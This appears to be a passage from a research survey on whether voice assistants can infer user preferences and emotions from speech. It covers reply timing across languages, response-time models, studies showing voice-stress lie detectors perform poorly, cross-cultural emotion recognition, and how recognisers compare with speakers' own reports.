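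These differences are small compared with the stereotype of long Nordic silences, but they could matter to a system with a fixed cut-off. If an assistant treated any gap over 700 ms as reluctance, the average Danish reply would fall 231 ms below the cut-off and the average Japanese reply 693 ms below. Replies may be slower still in other languages. *Expanded transition spaces* reports an average gap of 750 ms for 62 question-and-answer pairs in Garrwa, an Aboriginal Australian language, so the assistant would treat the average Garrwa reply as reluctant. This comparison is approximate because the paper's methods differed from those of Stivers and colleagues.

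Stivers and colleagues also found that the same factors affected reply time across the languages. People confirmed faster than they disconfirmed, and answered faster than they gave a non-answer such as "I don't know". They also tended to reply faster when the questioner was looking at them. Most voice assistants can't look at the user, so people may answer them more slowly than they would answer a person, even when equally willing.

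### Reply time as a measure of preference strength

Some researchers already use reply time in preference learning, but for choices between two options, not for pauses in speech. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) builds on evidence that people who strongly prefer to skip a product do so quickly. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that reply times are "essentially free to collect".

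The standard theory behind this work is the drift-diffusion model, which *ResponseRank* (2025) calls well supported. It treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero and moves up or down, partly at random, until it reaches one of two boundaries. In the version used by *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the boundaries are at +½ and −½, and the total drifts at a rate equal to d, the difference in reward between options A and B. The chance of choosing A then follows the usual logistic formula for reward models, with d as A's lead in score. The average decision time is

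tanh(d/2) / (2d)

When A is better by four points, the person chooses it 98.2% of the time and takes 0.12 units of time on average. Doubling the difference to eight points raises the choice rate only to 99.97% but halves the average time to 0.06 units. Reply time can therefore reveal differences in preference strength that choices alone hardly show.

In the same model, an unrelated delay would consistently make a system underestimate the strength of a user's preferences. If each choice of A scores +½ and each choice of B scores −½, the average score divided by the average decision time equals d exactly. If a slow connection adds 0.12 units to every reply in the four-point case, the choices stay the same but the measured time doubles, so the calculation gives a difference of two points instead of four.

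### Field tests of voice-stress tools

Police departments have bought software that treats strain in the voice as a sign of lying. According to its makers, trying to deceive someone causes stress, which changes how the vocal cords vibrate. Earlier laboratory studies suggested that such software could detect some changes caused by stress, but none had shown that it could distinguish the stress of lying from any other stress.

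In *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting*, Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues (2007) tested two popular programs, the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) and Layered Voice Analysis (LVA). They asked 319 people who had just been arrested in Oklahoma about their recent use of five drugs and checked the answers with urine tests. The table averages the results over the five drugs.

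| Program | Lies flagged as lies (hits) | True answers flagged as lies (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| CVSA | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| LVA | 21.4% | 4.8% |
| Both programs | 15.0% | 8.5% |

CVSA flagged true answers slightly more often than lies. LVA looks better on average, but that average depends heavily on the results for opiates and PCP, which very few people lied about. For each of the other three drugs, LVA caught between 8% and 13% of lies. LVA's expert examiners caught 4.4% of the lies, fewer than the 14.9% caught by interviewers with the usual week of training.

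Overall accuracy greatly overstated the tools' usefulness. The interviewers using CVSA classified 83.1% of answers correctly, but calling every answer true would have been right 90.4% of the time, because 763 of the 844 answers were true. *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008), published by the National Institute of Justice, which funded the study, reports that the programs were about 50% accurate when both hits and false alarms are counted, which is no better than chance.

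Even a perfect stress detector might have failed this test, because people who have just been arrested have good reason to be stressed whether or not they lie. An assistant has the same problem if it correctly detects strain in a driver's voice and must then work out whether its own reply caused it.

People did seem to lie less when they believed that the software could detect lies. Among those who had recently used drugs, 14% denied it, compared with 40% in an earlier study at the same jail without the software. The two studies involved different people and the earlier interview was longer, so the software may not explain the whole difference. Still, users who know that an assistant is scoring their voice might also change how they talk to it.

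Agencies still use these tools despite their poor results. *Guilty Voice* (Criminal Legal News, 2025) reports that California agencies have spent at least hundreds of thousands of dollars on CVSA since 2020, and that the state's prison system used it to undermine prisoners' complaints against staff.

### A two-second pause before "yes"

Suppose the assistant recommends a café near the driver's meeting and offers to add it to her route, and she says "yes" after two seconds. A person hearing that pause might well have expected her to refuse. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* quotes a telephone call in which a caller asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday and, after two seconds of silence, answers "Probably not" himself.

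The driver did accept, though. The finding that about two thirds of late replies are dispreferred helps predict whether a "yes" or a "no" is coming. It doesn't mean that two thirds of late acceptances are reluctant. Long gaps also make a "yes, but" more likely, so the lack of a "but" in her reply is weak evidence that she had no objection. The table lists the main explanations for her pause.

| Explanation | Does it count against the recommendation? | Evidence that would support it |
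|---|---|---|
| She dislikes the café but agrees anyway | Yes | She removes the stop later, drives past it, or turns down similar cafés |
| She doubts that the café is open or on her way | Partly, because the reply left out something she needed | She asks about it, or accepts quickly when the assistant includes those details |
| She likes another café almost as much | Only slightly | She names the other café, or alternates between the two on later trips |
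| She is searching for words or planning a longer reply | No | She corrects herself, or pauses longer before long replies than short ones |
| She is dealing with traffic | No | The car was braking or turning, and she replies faster when parked |
| She usually replies slowly, perhaps because of a stutter or a second language | No | She pauses as long before accepting things she has asked for herself |
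| The connection is slow | No | A clock on her own device records a much shorter gap |
| The assistant interrupted her or seemed not to have finished | No, though it is a fault in the assistant's timing | The recording contains overlapping speech or a misleading pause before the end of the reply |

Before drawing any conclusion about the driver, the assistant could check the last two explanations against its own records, then compare the pause with her usual reply time in similar traffic. Reluctance and a close choice would still be hard to tell apart, because either could lead to a slow "yes" followed by a visit to the café. The assistant could ask, "Would you like to hear another option?" If she says yes and picks somewhere else, the first recommendation probably wasn't her favourite. If she declines, she may be happy with the café or just want to get back to driving.

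## Comparisons across cultures and languages

In most of the listening experiments described so far, the listeners shared the speakers' language. A company that sells one assistant in many countries has a harder problem, because a single recogniser must work for speakers of dozens of languages. If frustration sounds much the same in Jakarta as in Berlin, the company can train the recogniser on recordings from one country and use it in the others. If not, a recogniser trained that way will misread users in some countries more than in others, probably in a consistent direction.

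Psychologists have studied how well people recognise emotions in voices from other cultures since at least the 1960s. They have repeatedly found that listeners do better than chance, but worse than they do with voices from their own culture. Psychologists call this difference the in-group advantage, and it is easy to mismeasure.

### The balanced design

Having listeners from each of two cultures judge speakers from both can separate an in-group advantage from differences in listeners' skill or speakers' clarity. If Canadian listeners recognise the emotions in English recordings more often than Chinese listeners do, they may have an in-group advantage, or they may just be better at this kind of test. If the Canadians do better with English recordings than with Mandarin ones, that may also be an in-group advantage, or the English speakers may have expressed themselves more clearly. Zhang and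 Pell used this balanced design, with scores that count both recall and precision. Random guessing would score about 0.05.

| | English recordings | Mandarin recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian listeners | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Chinese listeners | 0.62 | 0.78 |

Listeners averaged 0.775 on their own language and 0.575 on the other, an in-group advantage of 0.20. Neither group scored higher on both languages, as would be expected if one were better at the test, and neither set of recordings got higher scores from both groups, as would be expected if one were clearer. The gap might be larger for people living in China, since these Chinese listeners had moved to Montreal and most spoke some English.

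Both groups also judged Hindi, which was foreign to them, and scored only 0.40 and 0.44. Part of the difficulty probably came from the recordings rather than from listeners being outsiders, because even native listeners had recognised only 70% of the Hindi clips in earlier tests, compared with 90% of the English ones.

Few studies of emotion recognition across cultures are balanced, meaning that every group judges expressions from every group. Elfenbein and Ambady (2002), in *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*, combined the results of 97 studies. Matsumoto (2002), in *Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage in Judging Emotions*, counted only 21 balanced ones among them. In 66, several groups judged expressions from a single group, and in seven, a single group judged expressions from several. An assistant that uses one recogniser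 for all its users is like the single group of judges in those seven studies. Its developer needs to know what happens when the speakers vary, but most of this research varied only the judges.

### The size of the in-group advantage

Elfenbein and Ambady found that people recognised emotions across cultures at better than chance, but were more accurate with members of their own national, ethnic or regional group. This in-group advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, such as those that lived in the same country or telephoned each other more. Members of majority groups judged minorities less accurately than minorities judged them, which is a concern if a recogniser's training labels come mainly from the majority. Recognition across cultures was also lower in the balanced studies, so the unbalanced ones may overstate it.

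*Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021) combined 37 studies of voices alone, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners again recognized emotions at above-chance rates and were more accurate with speakers from their own culture. Accuracy was lower, and this in-group advantage larger, when the speakers' and listeners' cultures differed more on standard measures of national values.

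Scherer, Banse and Wallbott (2001), in *Emotion Inferences from Vocal Expression Correlate Across Languages and Cultures*, played 30 clips of four German radio actors to 428 students in nine countries. The actors spoke nonsense such as "Hat sundig pron you venzy", and the students labeled each clip as anger, fear, joy, sadness or neutral. German students were right 74% of the time, nine percentage points above the average of the other eight countries. Students in seven other Western countries scored between 62% and 69%, and Indonesian students scored 52%. Random guessing would have scored 20%.

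Some of that gap may come from the choice of clips. The researchers had kept the ones that another group of German students recognised best, and they had built the nonsense speech from syllables of six European languages, so it sounded foreign to Indonesian listeners. Apart from Switzerland, the countries ranked in order of how similar their languages are to German. But only the difference between Germany and Indonesia was statistically significant in pairwise comparisons, so the ranking among the Western countries may be due to chance.

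Scherer and colleagues emphasise that listeners in different countries made similar mistakes. The correlation between two countries' errors averaged 0.85, and was 0.75 for Germany and Indonesia. But their results for the joyful clips show a difference that matters a great deal for learning preferences.

| What listeners heard in joyful clips | German listeners | Indonesian listeners |
|---|---|---|
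| Joy | 48% | 28% |
| Neutral | 34% | 29% |
| Anger, fear or sadness | 18% | 43% |

When German listeners failed to recognize joy, they usually heard no particular emotion, while Indonesian listeners more often heard something unpleasant. The Indonesian listeners also heard joy in 21% of the frightened clips, compared with 3% for the Germans. There were only six joyful clips, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but an assistant that mistook joy for something unpleasant would treat a pleased user as displeased.

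Zhang and Pell's results also suggest that pleasure is harder than annoyance to hear in a foreign voice. For weak expressions of anger, the Canadians scored 0.64 on Mandarin and the Chinese scored 0.63 on English. For weak happiness, they scored 0.23 and 0.29, less than half their scores in their own languages. A recogniser with the same difficulty would detect slight annoyance in a foreign user much more reliably than slight pleasure.

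### Why people do better with their own group

According to dialect theory, all cultures express emotions in broadly similar ways, but each adds its own variations, much like a regional accent. Listeners do best with the variations they grew up with. A rival explanation is that people may try harder to understand members of their own group. An AI recogniser has no such motivation, so if that were the whole explanation, it might work equally well for every culture. If dialects are the cause, it will work best on the dialects in its training data.

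*The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* (Sauter, 2013) tested the two explanations with cheers, laughs, sighs and similar sounds. Thirty Dutch students recognised the emotions in Dutch sounds better than those in Namibian ones, but no better than those in British ones. They couldn't tell which sounds came from their own country, so they can't have been trying harder with those. In a second experiment, Sauter played Dutch listeners sets of mixed Dutch and foreign sounds, but described each set as either Dutch or foreign. The listeners' accuracy depended on where a sound came from, not on where they believed it came from.

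All the listeners were Dutch, so these experiments can't rule out that the Namibian recordings were simply less clear. They are evidence against motivation as the main cause, at least for sounds without words.

Children's development fits the idea that people learn a dialect. *The development of cross-cultural recognition of vocal emotion during childhood and adolescence* (Chronaki, Wigelsworth and colleagues, 2018) tested English-speaking children aged 8 to 10 and 11 to 13, and English-speaking adults. All three groups did better than chance in English, Spanish, Chinese and Arabic, and best in English. Older participants were better at recognising anger in English, but not in the foreign languages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is nearly perfect, the youngest group scored 0.74 for anger in English, 0.60 in Chinese, 0.55 in Spanish and 0.15 in Arabic. They scored higher in Chinese than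 in Spanish even though Spanish is much closer to English, so similarity between languages can't fully explain the scores. Because the study tested only English speakers, differences between the recordings could also explain the order.

Groups within one country can differ too. In *Cultural in-group advantage*, students from the United States, Africa and Europe judged emotions in the faces and voices of African Americans and European Americans. They were sometimes more accurate with people who shared their culture, and less often with people who shared their race. A separate recogniser for each country would therefore still miss some differences.

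Matsumoto doubts that the in-group advantage exists. He argues that a fair test needs expressions that are physically the same in both cultures, because differences in the expressions could otherwise produce an apparent advantage. He and his colleagues photographed Japanese and Caucasian people making exactly the same facial movements. For most emotions, American judges were more accurate than Japanese judges whichever group was in the photograph, which suggests a general difference between the judges rather than an in-group advantage.

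This test removes any dialect before the experiment starts. Sauter describes a study of facial expressions from Canada and Gabon in which the in-group advantage was largest for the emotions that the two groups expressed most differently, and disappeared when the expressions were identical. Matsumoto's requirement makes sense for finding out whether people process foreign expressions differently. But an assistant's users won't standardise how they sound, so the natural differences are what matter to a developer.

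### The dispute over universality

People in Germany and Indonesia may both have learned from films and television how an angry person is supposed to sound, so researchers look for listeners with little exposure to other cultures. In 2010, Disa Sauter and colleagues compared English people with Himba people from remote villages in Namibia. The listeners heard a short story about an emotional event and then chose the vocal sound that fitted it. They did this four times for each of nine emotions, and would get two of the four right on average by guessing, according to the textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*. When judging sounds from their own group, English listeners did better than chance on all nine emotions and Himba listeners on all but relief.

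*Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition* (Cosme, Tavares and colleagues, 2021) summarises a study by Sauter's team in which English and Himba listeners judged the emotions in each other's vocal sounds. English listeners recognised all the emotions in Himba sounds. Himba listeners recognised anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and amusement in English sounds, but not achievement or pleasure. The English did better overall, perhaps because they had more schooling, but each group had an advantage with its own sounds. Sauter's team concluded that people everywhere recognise the basic emotions, most of which are negative, while many positive signals are specific to a culture.

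In 2014, Maria Gendron and colleagues challenged the claim that people across cultures recognize the same emotions in vocal sounds. They played sounds made by English speakers to Himba and American listeners and asked them to describe the emotion in their own words, a method called free labelling. The Americans did better than chance on all nine emotions, and the Himba only on amusement. Adding a story to the task made little difference. Gendron's team argued that listeners may hear whether a sound is pleasant or unpleasant and work out the rest from the context or the choices available. If a story is about a death and the choices are a sob and a cheer, a listener can pick the sob just by hearing that it is unpleasant.

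Cosme and colleagues reply that free labelling introduces other differences between the groups. The Himba and American participants differed in education and wealth as well as culture, and describing an emotion in one's own words depends on language in a way that picking a sound does not. They add that a computer and an unfamiliar task can confuse or worry people who have never taken part in a study. But they also see a problem with using stories, because a researcher has to translate them and a small change in meaning could be mistaken for a cultural difference in how people hear emotion.

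Evidence from other countries suggests that listeners can hear more than valence. Laukka and colleagues tested positive and negative sounds separately, so listeners couldn't rely on telling pleasant from unpleasant. Swedish listeners still identified the emotion in 39% of positive and 45% of negative sounds from India, Kenya, Singapore and the United States, compared with 11% expected by chance. This doesn't settle the argument about the Himba, since both the actors and the listeners lived in well-connected countries. Listeners may also have used arousal to tell some of the emotions apart.

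The two sides disagree most about whether people everywhere hear specific emotions. An assistant that is learning preferences mainly needs to detect whether the user is pleased, not which specific emotion they feel. Even Gendron's view would be encouraging for developers if valence came across equally well in all cultures, but the Indonesian listeners' mistakes are a reason to doubt that it does.

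### Laughs and screams compared with speech

The Himba experiments used sounds without words, so they provide little evidence about speech. *Acoustic, emotional, and perceptual variation in human screams* (Engelberg, 2021) states that laughs and screams probably evolved before language, from calls that other animals also make. Laukka and colleagues explain that speaking requires precise movements of the lips, tongue and larynx, which limit how far a voice can change. Laughs and screams don't have to form words, so they can vary much more, and bodily changes such as heavy breathing may affect them more directly. Listeners often recognise emotions in these sounds more accurately than in speech.

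The Swedish listeners recognised some emotions far better than others, identifying relief 70% of the time but affection only 20%. They recognised amusement in 45% of the Kenyan clips meant to express it but in only 16% of the Indian ones, which they more often heard as surprise. Laukka and colleagues warn that the Indian actors may simply have been less successful at portraying amusement. We can't tell whether that is the reason, because all the listeners were Swedish. If Indian listeners had recognised amusement in the same clips, that would have pointed to a cultural difference.

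Developers might want to count laughter as approval more than any other sound. Szameitat and Szameitat (2024), in *Recognition of emotions in German laughter across cultures*, recorded spontaneous laughs from groups of German friends. The friends were laughing with joy at funny videos, laughing at other people's misfortunes in videos of nasty pranks, or being tickled. The researchers asked 161 people, mainly from Poland, the UK, India and Hong Kong, to identify each kind of laugh. The listeners got 49% right, compared with 33% for guessing. The British averaged 50.4%, the Indians 48.2% and the Hong Kong group 42.5%.

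These results show that the sound of a laugh carries some information about its cause across cultures, but a system should rely on it very little. Listeners mistook 36% of the laughs at someone's misfortune for joy, even though the study used only laughs that at least half of an earlier group of German listeners had classified correctly. If a driver laughs after the assistant sends her the wrong way, she probably isn't expressing satisfaction with the route.

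In their own experiment, Cosme and colleagues tried to remove some of the differences that make the Himba results hard to interpret. They compared 32 students from Portugal with 33 from Guinea-Bissau, a former Portuguese colony in West Africa. Both groups spoke Portuguese and were studying or had recently studied subjects such as nursing, medicine and biology. The students listened to 72 wordless sounds made by four Portuguese actors and chose among six emotions or "other".

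Both groups did better than chance on all six emotions. The students from Guinea-Bissau did about as well as the Portuguese on fear and relief but worse on amusement, anger, pleasure and sadness, with the largest gap for pleasure. They were also slower on every emotion, which could mean that either the sounds or the task was less familiar to them. All the actors were Portuguese, so the experiment can't separate an in-group advantage from a general difference in how the two groups handled the test. Still, a shared language and similar education weren't enough to make the groups hear the sounds alike. A developer offering one Portuguese-language assistant in Lisbon and Bissau couldn't assume that a recogniser built around listeners in one city would suit the other.

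### A recogniser trained on English and tested on Mandarin

Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, ran a similar comparison with machines. They took WavLM, a general speech model already trained on more than 94,000 hours of recordings, and trained it further to rate emotion in 104 hours of English podcasts. They then tested it on Taiwanese Mandarin, alongside a version trained on 102 hours of Mandarin instead.

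With no Mandarin training, the English recogniser was moderately worse than the Mandarin one, trailing it by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 on the CCC measure of agreement for both arousal and valence. These scores come from the recordings that the researchers used to choose between versions of their models. Two hours of Mandarin training were enough for the English recogniser to match the Mandarin one, which was trained on 102 hours, on arousal, but matching it on valence took 20 hours.

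Labelling twenty hours of speech means labelling 9,747 clips. The Mandarin collection used three to five annotators per clip, so a company would need about 29,000 to 49,000 judgements for each new language. The Mandarin-trained recogniser that the adapted English version matched was also poor at valence. On the final test, it had a CCC of 0.55 for arousal but only 0.27 for valence, and the adapted version also reached 0.27 for valence. The ordinary correlation for valence was about 0.37, so the recogniser's ratings accounted for about 13% of the variation in the annotators' ratings, compared with about 37% for arousal.

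Halmai and Gosztolya had expected valence to be harder to carry over to another language, but were surprised that it was so hard even for a recogniser trained on Mandarin. They suspect this is because WavLM was pretrained mostly on English. If so, the cultural bias began before the model was trained on emotion, and training on labelled Mandarin alone might not remove it. Valence also depends more on words than arousal does, and a model pretrained on little Mandarin would have learned little about which Mandarin words are pleasant.

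The test was favourable in that both collections contained spontaneous speech from online recordings and that their creators had used the same rating procedure. The average clip lasted between five and eight seconds. A real assistant would have to handle the change from podcasts to short commands, often with background noise, as well as the change of language.

Both collections record the emotion that raters perceived, so adapting the recogniser to Mandarin trained it to match the ratings of Mandarin speech. If the raters shared the speakers' culture, the recogniser could pick up some of their in-group advantage. It would also pick up any mistakes they had in common.

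### One assistant in many countries

Above-chance accuracy across cultures supports a modest use of the voice. After some local adaptation, a company could reasonably expect to detect a large rise in a user's arousal in a new country, and the assistant could then ask whether something was wrong. If the guess was mistaken, the user would lose a few seconds.

The evidence doesn't support using the same recogniser to reward replies in every country. Suppose a company scores a user's reaction +1 if it sounds joyful, 0 if neutral, and −1 if angry, frightened or sad. Scherer and colleagues' results show how the recogniser would score the German actors if it judged them as each group of listeners did.

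| Average score | Labels from German listeners | Labels from Indonesian listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Joyful clips | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Neutral clips | −0.10 | −0.23 |
| Difference | 0.40 | 0.08 |

Both groups recognised joy more often than chance. Yet with the Indonesian labels, a reply that delighted the user would lose points on average and score only slightly better than one that left the user indifferent. Subtracting each country's average score would correct the negative score, but the difference between the two replies would still be only 0.08. If the company then pooled the scores from all its users, those whose voices the recogniser read well would have about five times as much influence on what the assistant learned about delight. The speakers were actors reciting nonsense, so the differences in real speech could be smaller or larger.

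Recognition experiments also leave out how much emotion people choose to show. Zhang and Pell cite research suggesting that people in East Asian cultures tend to restrain their emotional expression more than North Americans do, and a study of Olympic athletes that found a similar difference at prize ceremonies. They expected Chinese listeners to assume more hidden feeling than Canadian listeners would, but the two groups judged speakers' feelings in much the same way. A recogniser trained on such judgements would not learn from them to allow for cultural differences in restraint. If users in one country thank an assistant in a flatter voice than equally satisfied users in another, a company comparing the two could easily conclude that its assistant was worse in the first country.

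## Comparisons with speakers' own reports, and between speakers

A researcher who wanted to know whether the driver was frustrated when she said "fine" would have to ask her. Few collections of recorded speech include speakers' own answers, so most emotion recognisers have been trained on listeners' judgements instead.

### A recogniser tested on speakers' own ratings

El-Tawil and colleagues trained several recognisers on listeners' ratings of podcast speech, then tested them against other speakers' ratings of themselves. One recogniser, built on the speech model WavLM, received only the sound, while others received only a transcript. The main test used 273 unscripted monologues by college students, who spoke for about two minutes and then rated their own arousal and valence. Listeners also rated the monologues in short segments. The table gives the agreement between each pair of ratings,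 measured by the CCC.

| Ratings compared | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Audio recogniser and listeners | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Audio recogniser and speakers | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Best transcript model and listeners | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Best transcript model and speakers | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Listeners and speakers | −0.04 | 0.30 |

The audio recogniser could predict how excited the students sounded to listeners, but not how excited they said they felt. This may be because the listeners' ratings of arousal didn't rise and fall with the speakers' own (last row), so learning to predict the listeners' ratings didn't help the recogniser predict the speakers'. Differences in how people use a rating scale can lower the CCC, but they can't make it negative on their own, because the CCC always has the same sign as the ordinary correlation. Training on more podcasts with listeners' labels would probably improve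 the recogniser's predictions of listeners' ratings but not of speakers' own.

Valence could be inferred more reliably, mainly from speakers' words. Even the audio recogniser's result of 0.26 may partly depend on words. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller, 2025) notes that speech models of this kind pick up some of what a person says as well as how they say it.

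Self-reported valence was much easier to predict when a monologue seemed to matter to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model, gpt-oss-20B, score each monologue's personal significance from 1 to 5, partly by whether the events were real or hypothetical. The same model estimated valence from the transcripts, and its CCC with the speakers' ratings was 0.8 at level 5, 0.49 at level 4, and close to zero at levels 1 and 2. Language models consistently outperformed the audio recogniser on monologues of similar significance, so the high CCCs are evidence about words more than about tone.

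The 0.8 calls for some caution because the same model picked out the significant monologues and made the predictions. It may have given higher significance scores to monologues that were easier for it to interpret. The researchers checked a random tenth of these scores for obvious errors, but had no expert ratings to compare them with. The top level may also contain few monologues, since only 273 were split across five levels. If the result holds up, an assistant might be able to tell how a user feels when she talks about an illness in her family, but a request to move a meeting would probably score near the bottom of the significance scale.

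### Speakers who watched their own recordings

In El-Tawil and colleagues' other test, the audio recogniser matched speakers' own ratings almost as well as it matched listeners' ratings. Its score fell from 0.61 to 0.53 for arousal and from 0.45 to 0.42 for valence. But these speakers were actors performing scenes, and they rated their emotions after watching the recordings, which put them in much the same position as any other viewer.

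Busso and Narayanan (2008) had earlier compared six of these actors' ratings with those of outside raters in *The expression and perception of emotions*. On numerical scales, the actors agreed with the outside raters about as well as the outside raters agreed with everyone else. The actors agreed less when they had to name an emotion. Adding an actor's labels slightly lowered kappa in all six cases, while adding another outside rater's labels raised it in four of the six. The actors rejected every emotion on the list for 9.6% of their turns, compared with 1.4% for the outside raters, and wrote in alternatives such as "irritation" and "curious". Some of the disagreement therefore came from the actors making finer distinctions rather than from opposite readings.

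In *Arousal and Valence prediction in spontaneous emotional speech* (2009), Truong, van Leeuwen and colleagues recorded spontaneous speech from 28 people playing a shooting game with a friend as teammate. They provoked the players with sudden monsters and faulty controls. The players then watched recordings of themselves and the game, and every ten seconds rated what they had felt. Six observers rated 2,400 short clips of the players' faces and voices without seeing the game. The next table compares how well speakers and observers agreed in the three collections.

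| Speech | When the speakers rated themselves | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' monologues | Straight after speaking | −0.04 | 0.30 |
| Players talking during a game | After the session, from a recording | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Actors' scenes | Later, from a recording | 0.56 | 0.78 |

The players' figures are correlations and the others are CCCs, so the players' agreement would be the same or lower if measured by CCC. Watching a recording may have brought speakers' ratings closer to observers' ratings, but acting probably explains much of the difference between the last two rows, since actors try to make feelings visible. An assistant's user is most like the students, because she isn't performing and doesn't watch a recording before saying how she felt.

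Truong and colleagues also trained one recogniser on the players' ratings and another on the observers'. The first reached correlations of only 0.25 for arousal and 0.18 for valence, compared with 0.55 and 0.41 for the second. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each observer rating averaged three people's judgements, which cancels some random error, while each player's rating was a single judgement, made without being able to pause the recording to think.

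As a rough calculation, if half the variation in any one person's ratings is random error, a perfect recogniser would correlate at only √0.5, or 0.71, with single ratings and √0.75, or 0.87, with averages of three. A recogniser that scores 0.55 against the observers should then score about 0.45 against the players. The actual score was 0.25, so random error of this size would explain only about a third of the drop from 0.55. Noisier labels also make training harder, which could explain some of the rest.

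### Feelings reported in daily life

Monologues and shooting games are unusual situations, so some researchers have collected speech and self-reports by phone. Koch, Bemmann and colleagues (2026), in *Collecting Prosody in the Wild*, had 560 people in Germany rate their feelings in an evening questionnaire and then read set sentences aloud. The researchers chose the words, so only the delivery could reveal how someone felt. The rank correlation between predictions from 9,877 recordings and the speakers' ratings was 0.12 to 0.13 for arousal and 0.02 to 0.03 for valence.

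These numbers are easier to interpret as how often the system would choose correctly between two recordings whose speakers gave different ratings. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.12 means the system would pick the more activated speaker about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. For valence, it would be right about 51% of the time.

The researchers acknowledge that reading from a script may limit how much emotion people express. Unscripted speech gave better results in *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 12,285 short phone recordings from 934 people. Its models reached rank correlations of 0.37 for contentment, 0.35 for arousal and 0.24 for sadness. A correlation of 0.37 is equivalent to picking out the more contented of two speakers about 63% of the time. The strongest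 signal came from the content of people's speech.

The arousal result also suggests that models can do better than El-Tawil and colleagues' score of nearly zero. Their audio recogniser learned from listeners' judgements, whereas the models in the phone study learned from speakers' own reports and also used the words spoken.

*Semantic content outperforms speech prosody in predicting affective experience in naturalistic settings* compares words and tone directly. Across 25,403 everyday recordings, predictions from prosody had a median correlation of 0.17 with how speakers said they felt, compared with 0.33 for predictions from content. The three phone studies may share some participants, so their results may not be independent.

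A different kind of experiment, reported in *Semantic Differentiation in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Guo, Francoeur and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. The researchers had 97 students watch emotional film clips, describe the most affecting scene and say how it made them feel. Models using the transcripts identified the students' reported emotions with an F1 of about 0.77. Models using the sound did much worse, and often gave the same one or two common emotions for everyone. The researchers think this was because most students spoke in a steady, neutral tone. The transcripts also had an advantage because the researchers had asked students to put their feelings into words. An assistant could get the same advantage by asking users how they feel.

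Knowing what had just happened to the students wasn't enough to infer their feelings either. In about a fifth of cases, the strongest emotion a student reported wasn't the one the researchers had chosen the clip to provoke. An assistant could make the same kind of mistake by assuming that bad news about a calendar must have caused frustration.

The correlations in the phone studies reflect differences between people as well as between moments. Some people are generally more content than others and may also talk differently, so a system could score fairly well without detecting changes in any one person's mood. An assistant that learns from reactions needs to detect how a user's feelings change from one reply to the next, which could be harder.

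### Whether self-report is a sound standard

Self-reports are also imperfect evidence of what people feel. Busso and Narayanan warn that people may not be aware of their own emotional state. People may also use rating scales differently, so that one person's 4 out of 6 is another's 5. In the student monologues, each rating covered two minutes of speech, during which the student's feelings may have changed. People may also report what seems appropriate, so a driver who tells her assistant she is fine out of politeness might give the same answer on a questionnaire.

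Random errors in self-reports would lower every score, but they can't explain why words predict the same reports better than tone does. Systematic errors are a more serious objection. If some people habitually describe themselves as content and choose cheerful words, their words will predict their reports without revealing their feelings. Without a direct measure of feeling, it is hard to know how often this happens.

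These problems don't make listeners' labels a better guide to feelings. A label also depends partly on who the listener is. Tavernor and Mower Provost (2025), in *More Similar than Dissimilar*, built a recogniser with a separate output for each of 1,998 raters. On most measures, it predicted ratings better than one trained only on each clip's average rating.

Giordano and colleagues argue that developers should state whose label a system is trying to predict, because the choice changes how accurate the system seems. On the same acted Italian recordings, their best average recall was 82.5% when the correct answer was the emotion the speaker had tried to express, and 74.6% when it was the emotion most listeners gave.

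All five listeners agreed on 26% of the Italian clips, and they chose the acted emotion every time. When the most common answer had only two votes, with no tie, it matched the acted emotion 48% of the time. Agreement among listeners is therefore a good sign that they have understood what an actor is trying to show. The collection doesn't record what the speakers felt, so it can't show whether agreement is also a good sign that listeners have recognized a speaker's actual feelings.

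Giordano and colleagues trained recognisers on all five listeners' votes instead of just the winning answer. The recognisers' probabilities then matched the split among listeners much more closely, and their top answers were about as accurate as before. An assistant could use such probabilities to ignore ambiguous clips, though they would still be estimates of what listeners would hear.

The right standard depends on what the assistant is trying to do. If it only needs to avoid sounding cheerful to someone who sounds upset, listeners' labels may be suitable. If it is trying to learn whether the driver was satisfied, she is a better authority than a stranger who hears two seconds of her voice. A researcher can also ask her what she thought of the reply, and her answer is closer to a preference than any label for her mood.

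### How much speakers differ

Voices differ between people by much more than most recognisers can easily correct for. In Koch, Bemmann and colleagues' phone recordings, differences between speakers accounted for 67% of the variation in loudness, 69% of the variation in how clear or noisy the voice was, and about a third of the variation in pitch range. Some of the variation in loudness probably came from the phones and how people held them. Reading cheerful or gloomy sentences instead of neutral ones shifted the average of each cue by no more than 0.13 standard deviations. The same sets of acoustic measurements that barely predicted feelings predicted the speaker's sex correctly about 92% of the time.

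A recogniser's overall score doesn't show how well it works for each speaker, as Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2024) point out in *Enrolment-based personalisation for improving individual-level fairness in speech emotion recognition*. In a later comparison of 43 audio models, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured inequality between speakers with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if a recogniser works equally well for everyone and approaches 1 if it works for only one speaker.

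For podcast speech, the average Gini coefficient was 0.329. If the average speaker's score were 50%, two speakers picked at random would differ by 33 percentage points on average. Some of that difference could be luck, because a speaker with only a few clips can easily get a very high or low score. Models that did better overall tended to be somewhat fairer between speakers. On recordings of German children, however, overall performance had almost no relationship with fairness, and larger models tended to be less fair.

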